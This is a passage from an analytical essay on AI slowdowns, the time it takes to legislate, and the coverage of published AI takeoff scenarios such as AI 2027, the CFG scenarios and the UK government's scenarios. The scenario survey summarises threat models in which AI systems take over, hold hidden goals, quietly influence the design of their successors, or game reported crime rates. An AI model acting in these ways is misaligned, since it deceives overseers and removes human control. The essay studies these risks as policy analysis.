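| OpenAI's September pause | The company's own decision | No end date announced | Stopped work at one company; too recent to show in trends |
| US–China dialogue | No limit on development | Next exchange due by November | None |
| White House accord | Nothing enforceable in law | No end date | None |

The August pauses were too short to show up in the usual measures. The top score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, so a two-week halt at every company would leave it about half a point lower than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its largest run could go ahead. Its September pause is broader, but Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident on 20 September, so the industry as a whole did not stop.

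### Competition against visible harm

Accidents led two companies to pause within weeks, without any new law. This disproves the strongest claim about competition, that no company will ever stop while its rivals continue. It also fits the research agenda that Clark summarises, which suggests that the timing of a slowdown may depend more on public perception and striking incidents than on careful measurement of risk.

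But harm can produce restraint only if people see it. An AI system that quietly influenced the design of its successor might cause no incident until it was too late to respond. Companies also tend to fix the fault that embarrassed them and carry on. A pause after a break-in may lead to better isolation of AI agents without changing how fast AI capabilities grow.

Competition better explains why the pauses were short and the agreements weak. On the day of the accord, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Even people who badly want a slowdown take rivals into account. In an illustrative calculation, the AI Futures Project puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development goes at full speed. It would try to reduce this only to about 40%, because it assumes the United States is acting alone and wants to stay ahead of China. It suggests limiting the risk to about 1% a month for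 each of three companies, which adds up to roughly 42% over 18 months.

Some opponents of slowing down also expect less change from AI. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi observes that critics of the employees' letter want AI to go fast, but the pace they imagine is "not all that fast", even though it would be very fast by historical standards. Someone who expects a few extra percentage points of economic growth has much less reason to accept inspections than someone who expects decades of progress in a year.

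Governments might also impose restraint by force. Clark describes a strategy paper by the research organisation RAND in which one option is for the United States to halt its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes. RAND treats the feasibility of voluntary restraint as one of the main unknowns. Evidence from 2026 suggests that accidents can delay development by a few weeks. A slowdown of a year or more would probably require rules that also bind competitors.

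### When there is too little time to legislate

Laws take time to come into force even when politicians agree. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, dates from December 2025. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the length of task AI can complete grows about sevenfold between those dates. If it doubled every month, it would grow several thousandfold, and the law would apply to AI far more capable than any that existed when it was drafted.

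Elections are slower still. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, and a court case can easily last as long. If AI research ran ten times as fast as before, voters would be judging decisions that no longer mattered much. Hanson expects fast machine minds to favour organisations that decide quickly, leaving human committees and regulators with little influence.

Faster AI can help with some of this. Chan and colleagues suggest using it to support policymaking, and they think cyber defence might keep up with cyber attacks because both are mostly digital. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

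Like Forethought, they conclude that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion starts. A legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only when, say, independent auditors find that AI is doing most AI research and that progress has doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already order a slowdown with little preparation, though preparing would make it cheaper and more effective.

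Whoever writes such a law has to settle difficult questions in advance, including how to decide when the conditions have been met, how much error to accept and how the restrictions will end. The rules also have to fit the danger, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues, because a limit on training does little about a harmful model that people can already download. Emergency powers can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.

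## Why have so few takeoff scenarios been worked out in detail?

Anyone who drafts an emergency law before an intelligence explosion has to imagine how the explosion might go, and few people have worked that out in detail. Hanson has described an economy of brain emulations at book length, and a handful of groups have written shorter narratives about trained AI, mostly since 2025. Together these cover a small fraction of the ways a takeoff could happen.

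### Counting the possibilities

Suppose we describe a takeoff by only six features:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Speed of capability growth | Decades, years or months |
| Technical route | Emulation, trained AI or some other design |
| Number of leaders | One, a few or many |
| Role of the state | Bystander, regulator or developer |
| Who gets the gains | A few owners, a few countries or most of the world |
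| Do the systems do what their developers intend? | Yes or no |

Five features with three possible values each and a sixth with two give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 combinations. This number is only a rough guide, because other people would choose other features, and adding one more feature with three values would raise the total to 1,458.

There are too many possible takeoff scenarios for anyone to write them all up. Romeo Dean worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and he later wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* on three Sundays. At that pace, writing 486 scenarios would take him every Sunday for 28 years. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a much more careful scenario, took up most of the team's time for a year.

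Morphological analysis, a method that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, shortens such a list. Analysts check whether each pair of values could be true at once, instead of reading every combination. The six features above contain only 120 such pairs, and rejecting a pair removes every combination that contains it. For example, an analyst might decide that a takeoff can't have many leaders if the state develops the AI itself, which removes 54 combinations. Deciding that a takeoff lasting only months can't have many leaders either removes another 36, leaving 396.

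The second decision is debatable, though. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described a "flash economy" in which several AI systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world's industries among themselves. An analyst must already have a theory of how takeoffs work to rule out a fast takeoff with many leaders, and people who disagree with that theory will end up with a different list.

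The British government used this method in 2023. Officials chose five uncertainties about AI in 2030 and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They kept the 13 that seemed plausible and coherent, and experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative (Government Office for Science, *AI Scenarios 2030*, 2026).

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank usually called CFG, started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG gives four examples of what it struck out, and these alone would cut the 512 to 210:

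- an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research
- no automated AI research and no reliable way to align very capable AI
- a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else, a narrow American lead over China, and no treaty
- powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale

Only the third comes close to a contradiction. CFG defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, so both statements could be true if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone. The second describes the world as it was when CFG was writing, but CFG considered alignment less critical in that scenario. It left out the fourth because misuse is more relevant to policy, "not because it is unlikely". Some of the gaps are therefore deliberate, and a missing scenario doesn't necessarily mean that experts found it impossible.

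### What the existing scenarios cover

The most thoroughly explored scenarios are AI takeovers, in which AI systems with goals people wouldn't want end up making the most important decisions. In the classic version, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else. In Critch's flash economy, several systems make that jump. In Kokotajlo's gradual takeoff, one AI slowly gains the lead through purchases and research. Christiano has written three stories with many systems and no sudden jump. In one of them, AI systems gradually take over jobs such as law enforcement and learn to reduce reported crime rather than actual crime. Critch's "production web" is harsher, because automated companies maximise output until they use up things people need to live, such as drinking water.

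These seven stories include sudden and gradual takeoffs, with one winner or many. But the AI is misaligned in all of them, so they cover only half of the list of 486. They also don't cover every kind of disaster. Alexis Carlier and two colleagues asked AI safety and governance researchers how an existential catastrophe from AI would happen, if one did. On average, respondents gave about half of the probability to three of these stories, a quarter to war and misuse, and the remaining quarter to something else.

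CFG's *The future of AI*, published in 2025, covers more possibilities, with five scenarios that each have two endings. The scenarios are arranged by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control advanced AI. In some scenarios, a single event determines the ending. In the Plateau scenario, the leading company bets everything on an enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes a useful, widely available tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases an open model of similar ability, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The Arms Race scenario originally led to acute conflict, but after experts objected, CFG added an ending in which the United States and China reach an uneasy truce.

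The Government Office for Science updated its scenarios in June 2026. It now treats job losses separately from the use of AI, which brings the number of uncertainties to six, and it scores each from 1 to 5. It describes five of the 15,625 possible combinations. AI progress is slow in two scenarios and continues in two others, and each pair includes at least one scenario in which AI is reasonably secure. Progress takes off only in the fifth, in which the United States controls the best systems, states race each other, and AI systems have hidden goals. A policymaker who relied on these scenarios would not consider a takeoff with secure AI or with close cooperation between states. The office also acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will be used more widely, although law, cost or distrust could prevent this.

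AI 2027 is a single story with two endings, human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Its detail makes it possible to check. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a well-known coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a prediction of 85%. (OpenAI has since reported that most of the hard problems it audited in that benchmark had faulty tests, so this miss may not mean much.)

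The most important error concerns power. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead, but the team now puts the real lead at zero to two months. One reader asked how the team could grade this without saying which company was ahead. The 65% also depends on giving each category equal weight. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power.

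If events moved at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so it moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) then moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. All of this grading covers the years before the takeoff, so it gives some reason to trust the team's sense of near-term technology but hardly any to trust its account of what governments would do with superhuman AI.

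Dean's story branches in 2032, when AI becomes better than any human programmer. In the fast branch, AI invents a new kind of algorithm and becomes superintelligent within months. The United States wins the race, but people eventually lose control of the AI. In the slow branch, progress depends on data from AI systems at work in the world, and China wins because it has more robots collecting that data. China's leaders keep control of the AI. Dean explains that these outcomes go together because the United States starts with more computing power, while a slower takeoff gives China time to catch up and everyone more time to solve alignment. His argument is reasonable, but he describes only two of the eight possible combinations of speed, winner and control.

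*AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, according to a reader who quotes the team's economic model. Another reader argues that the politics is underdeveloped, because voters are alarmed about AI and presidential candidates compete to sound tough, yet nobody proposes that the government take over the AI companies.

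| Scenarios | What changes between them | What is fixed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven takeover stories | Speed, number of AI systems, and the goals those systems have | AI that does what people intend |
| CFG | Speed, number of leaders, treaties, open models | Job loss, public backlash and a month-long jump to superintelligence aren't among the nine core questions |
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs, cooperation | British policy, by design; probabilities; very capable AI that few people use |
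| AI 2027 | Two endings | One clear American leader and a race with China |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | Speed, with the winner and human control changing alongside it | Six of the eight combinations of those three |
| *AI 2040* | One recommended path | A government takeover of AI companies |

Several combinations seem to be missing from all of them. Nobody combines emulation with a detailed account of today's states, although Shulman's sketch of a state project is a start. The six sets in the table are all about other kinds of AI. None follows a growth spurt in AI research that ends well short of superintelligence, and none has a leader from outside the United States and China. None describes a peaceful world in which AI could do nearly every job but voters keep it out of most of them. CFG's truce ending comes closest, but in it governments restrict commercial AI because they fear hidden military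 projects.

### Why the gaps exist

Detailed scenarios are scarce in good part because they take so much time and expert help. After finishing *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wrote that "these megaprojects take so much time" and wasn't sure it would start another. CFG spent eight months on its scenarios and consulted 20 experts in fields such as Chinese AI governance and biological weapons. Some of the people it wanted couldn't spare the time. The British set drew on more than 70 experts in 2023.

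The work also crosses several disciplines. Dean lists the questions he most needed answered, and he mostly had to guess the answers. They include how soon China can build its own advanced chip-printing machines, when humanoid robots will be common, how many jobs AI will destroy, and whether unemployment would push governments to slow AI down. Few people know much about even two of these. After he talked to experts about the chip-printing machines, he decided the dates in his story were too early. He could write a first draft in three Sundays, but getting it right takes much more work.

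Economists' models don't fill the gaps, because they mostly hold politics fixed. GATE, for example, has a single planner and no governments. Modelers probably leave politics out because it is hard to put into equations. Economists can estimate how easily firms replace workers with machines, but no one has a comparable estimate of how a parliament would respond to a million lost jobs.

Efficiency is also easier to model than intelligence, as Ord admits. We can measure how much computing power a better algorithm saves, but we have no unit for the quality of an idea. This may have shaped the scenarios, and Dean's experience is consistent with that conjecture. He found the endings hardest to write and calls them vibes-based and the weakest part of his story. A writer can describe a company with a million fast programmers by extending what programmers do now, but can't do the same for minds that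 think of things no person would.

Another possible explanation, though not a convincing one, is that people react to forecasts. If a scenario describes Chinese spies stealing an American model, the company may improve its security and prevent the theft. Forecasters hope for such reactions, and *AI 2040* was written to influence governments. Armies still write plenty of war plans, even though generals read and react to them.

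Imitation among the scenarios is easier to document. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. CFG names it as an early guide to which factors to track. CFG also used AI 2027's estimates of future computing power and consulted Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. Dean helped write AI 2027, and a reader of Dean's own story said it gave him the conviction to write one too. So when these scenarios agree about a race between American and Chinese companies, we shouldn't count them as several independent opinions.

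It is less clear that imitation has crowded out other scenarios, because many imitators might otherwise have written nothing. But shared instructions could narrow the range. At a workshop before AI 2027, participants had two hours to write a scenario, and the organisers told them to make it at least as likely as any equally detailed story they could think of. Dean's own tips include "probably" thinking only about the United States and China. If everyone writes the story they find most likely, there will be many versions of a few popular combinations and none of the rest.

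The people who know most may also be unable to publish. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, his job limited what he could say in public, and the sequel he had promised didn't appear until after he left. Kokotajlo also says he "chickened out" in 2021 of publishing the scenario's later years, so his employer wasn't the only obstacle.

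The last explanation is that conditional analysis earns little credit. A forecaster who turns out to be right can become famous. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits AI 2027 with worldwide fame and with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. Someone who works out what would follow from an unlikely assumption usually never learns whether the analysis was right, because the assumption never comes true. This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have measured how academics or funders reward the two kinds of work. But it fits critics' discussion of *The Age of Em*, much of which was about whether emulations would come first rather than what would follow if they did.

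### Hanson's case for studying one unlikely scenario

Hanson argues that we neglect the future compared with the past. Far more people study history than seriously study the future, although we can influence only the future. He wrote *The Age of Em* partly to show how much standard economics and physics can tell us once we fix a few assumptions, in response to the usual objection that we can't know what will happen.

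Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a scenario has a 1% chance of happening, and a good analysis of it would let people avoid losses worth a thousandth of one year's world output, or about $110 billion. The analysis would then be worth about $1.1 billion on average, and a book costs far less. Even a scenario with a one in 486 chance would justify spending over $200 million. The argument is weakest in assuming that people would read the analysis and act on it. In *AI 2040*, a discussion thread opened by Tremlett (2026), one commenter says he has always struggled to see whom such scenarios are for, and doubts that politicians are the audience.

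Hanson's method is also useful even if his scenario doesn't come true, because his reasoning about copying and wages applies to trained AI too. A detailed study of one combination can therefore cover part of many others, though it is hard to know in advance which part.

### The case against more mapping

Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true but often makes it more convincing. If each step in a scenario has an 80% chance given the ones before, a ten-step scenario has about an 11% chance of happening, and a 20-step scenario about 1%. At a 1982 conference, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the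 Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though its scenario included the same break in relations and required an invasion as well.

Scenario writers know this. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that thinking through specific ones is useful even when each is unlikely. The workshop organisers advise writers to answer complaints about unjustified assumptions by asking whether the critic can suggest any change, other than deleting material, that would make the story more likely. If the critic can't, the organisers consider the writer to have succeeded.

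That is a fair way to compare a scenario with equally detailed rivals, but it doesn't help a minister decide how much to rely on the scenario. The best of 486 stories might still have only a 5% chance of coming true. A vivid story can also keep its influence after its authors have changed their minds. AI 2027's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The team's expected dates moved later during 2025, but the title still contains the original year.

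A better argument for detail is that others can see when a detailed forecast is wrong. The AI Futures Project describes its method as writing a concrete story, waiting, checking whether events are following it, and adjusting the forecast to match the real pace. Nobody could do this with a prediction that AI will be "transformative". Writing a scenario can also lead its author to change their mind before there are any events to check, as Dean did about Chinese chip-making.

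Critics could accept all this and still prefer to look for plans that work in many scenarios. If one plan is worth 100 in a scenario with a 10% chance and nothing otherwise, and another is worth 15 in every scenario, the second is better on average, 15 to 10, and nobody has to guess which scenario will happen. Researchers might do more good by finding such plans than by writing another 50 pages about a single scenario.

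But someone has to check that a plan works in many scenarios, and the details often decide whether it does. A ban on powerful open models would help in CFG's Plateau ending, where hackers strip the safeguards from one and attack thousands of businesses. It could do harm in another CFG ending, where a few companies control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them, and open models would be one of the only alternatives. A short description of either future might have made the ban look like a safe choice.

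Working out a scenario in detail can also help people find plans they weren't looking for. In CFG's scenario of a truce between the United States and China, neither side can tell whether the other is cheating, partly because no independently verified register of AI chips exists. A government could start building one now, at modest cost, and it would be useful in any future where states want to limit AI. The Government Office for Science wants officials to use its scenarios this way, testing a policy against each one and changing it where it fails.

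Filling in all 486 combinations would still be a waste of effort. Scenarios also go out of date quickly, since CFG found that a month or two could substantially change its projections. Changing one feature at a time in an existing scenario would be more useful. Each combination has only 11 others that differ from it in a single feature, and most of the original text would still apply. AI 2027 is an obvious place to start, because its authors now think the leading company is at most two months ahead, and a race that close could end differently.
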